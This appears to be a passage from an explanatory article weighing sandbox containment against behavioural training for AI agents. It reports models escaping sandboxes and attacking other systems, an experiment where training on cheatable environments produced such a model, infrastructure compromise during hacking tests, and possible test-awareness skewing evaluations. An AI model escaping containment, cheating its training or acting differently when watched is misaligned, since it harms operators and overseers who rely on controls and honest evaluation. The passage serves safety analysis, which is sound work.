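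Tighter containment also delays other work. AISI took about two months to resume most of its evaluations, while developers kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks. In an earlier security drive that began in April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. Anthropic still missed the fault behind the July incidents because the drive largely left out evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Before committing that much time and staff to stronger barriers, an operator should at least list every place where its agents run.

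When an agent does ordinary work, strict limits can push people to widen its access. A package service that works well therefore also improves safety, because it gives people less reason to ask for open internet access.

A deeper objection is that containment leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Anthropic says its own repairs do not address why a model took dangerous actions. To study that question, it trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In a world simulated by another AI model, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Few developers would train a model this way on purpose, but faulty environments do get into ordinary training. In an April review, Anthropic flagged more than 10%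 of the environments in its production training mix for problems, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

Better behaviour could prevent a lot of harm. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during hacking tests could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. If both layers of a sandbox are open in 1 run out of 485, and a better-behaved agent exploits the opening in only 1 in 100 of those runs, incidents fall to 1 run in 48,500. Unlike any barrier, good behaviour also protects against open paths that nobody knows about.

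However, it is much harder to verify than a firewall. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models attacked less because their training had improved or because they were aware they were being tested. AISI says containment should hold even if a model chooses to test its boundaries, and the Australian government warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents like its own, but that this may change as models become stronger.

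Training and containment complement each other because a flaw in one does not cause a flaw in the other. A kernel bug, for example, does not make a model reckless. But their failures are not fully independent, because an impossible task can push an agent both to ignore its limits and to spend hours searching the sandbox for a way out. The runs that put the most strain on the model's training therefore also put the most strain on the barrier.
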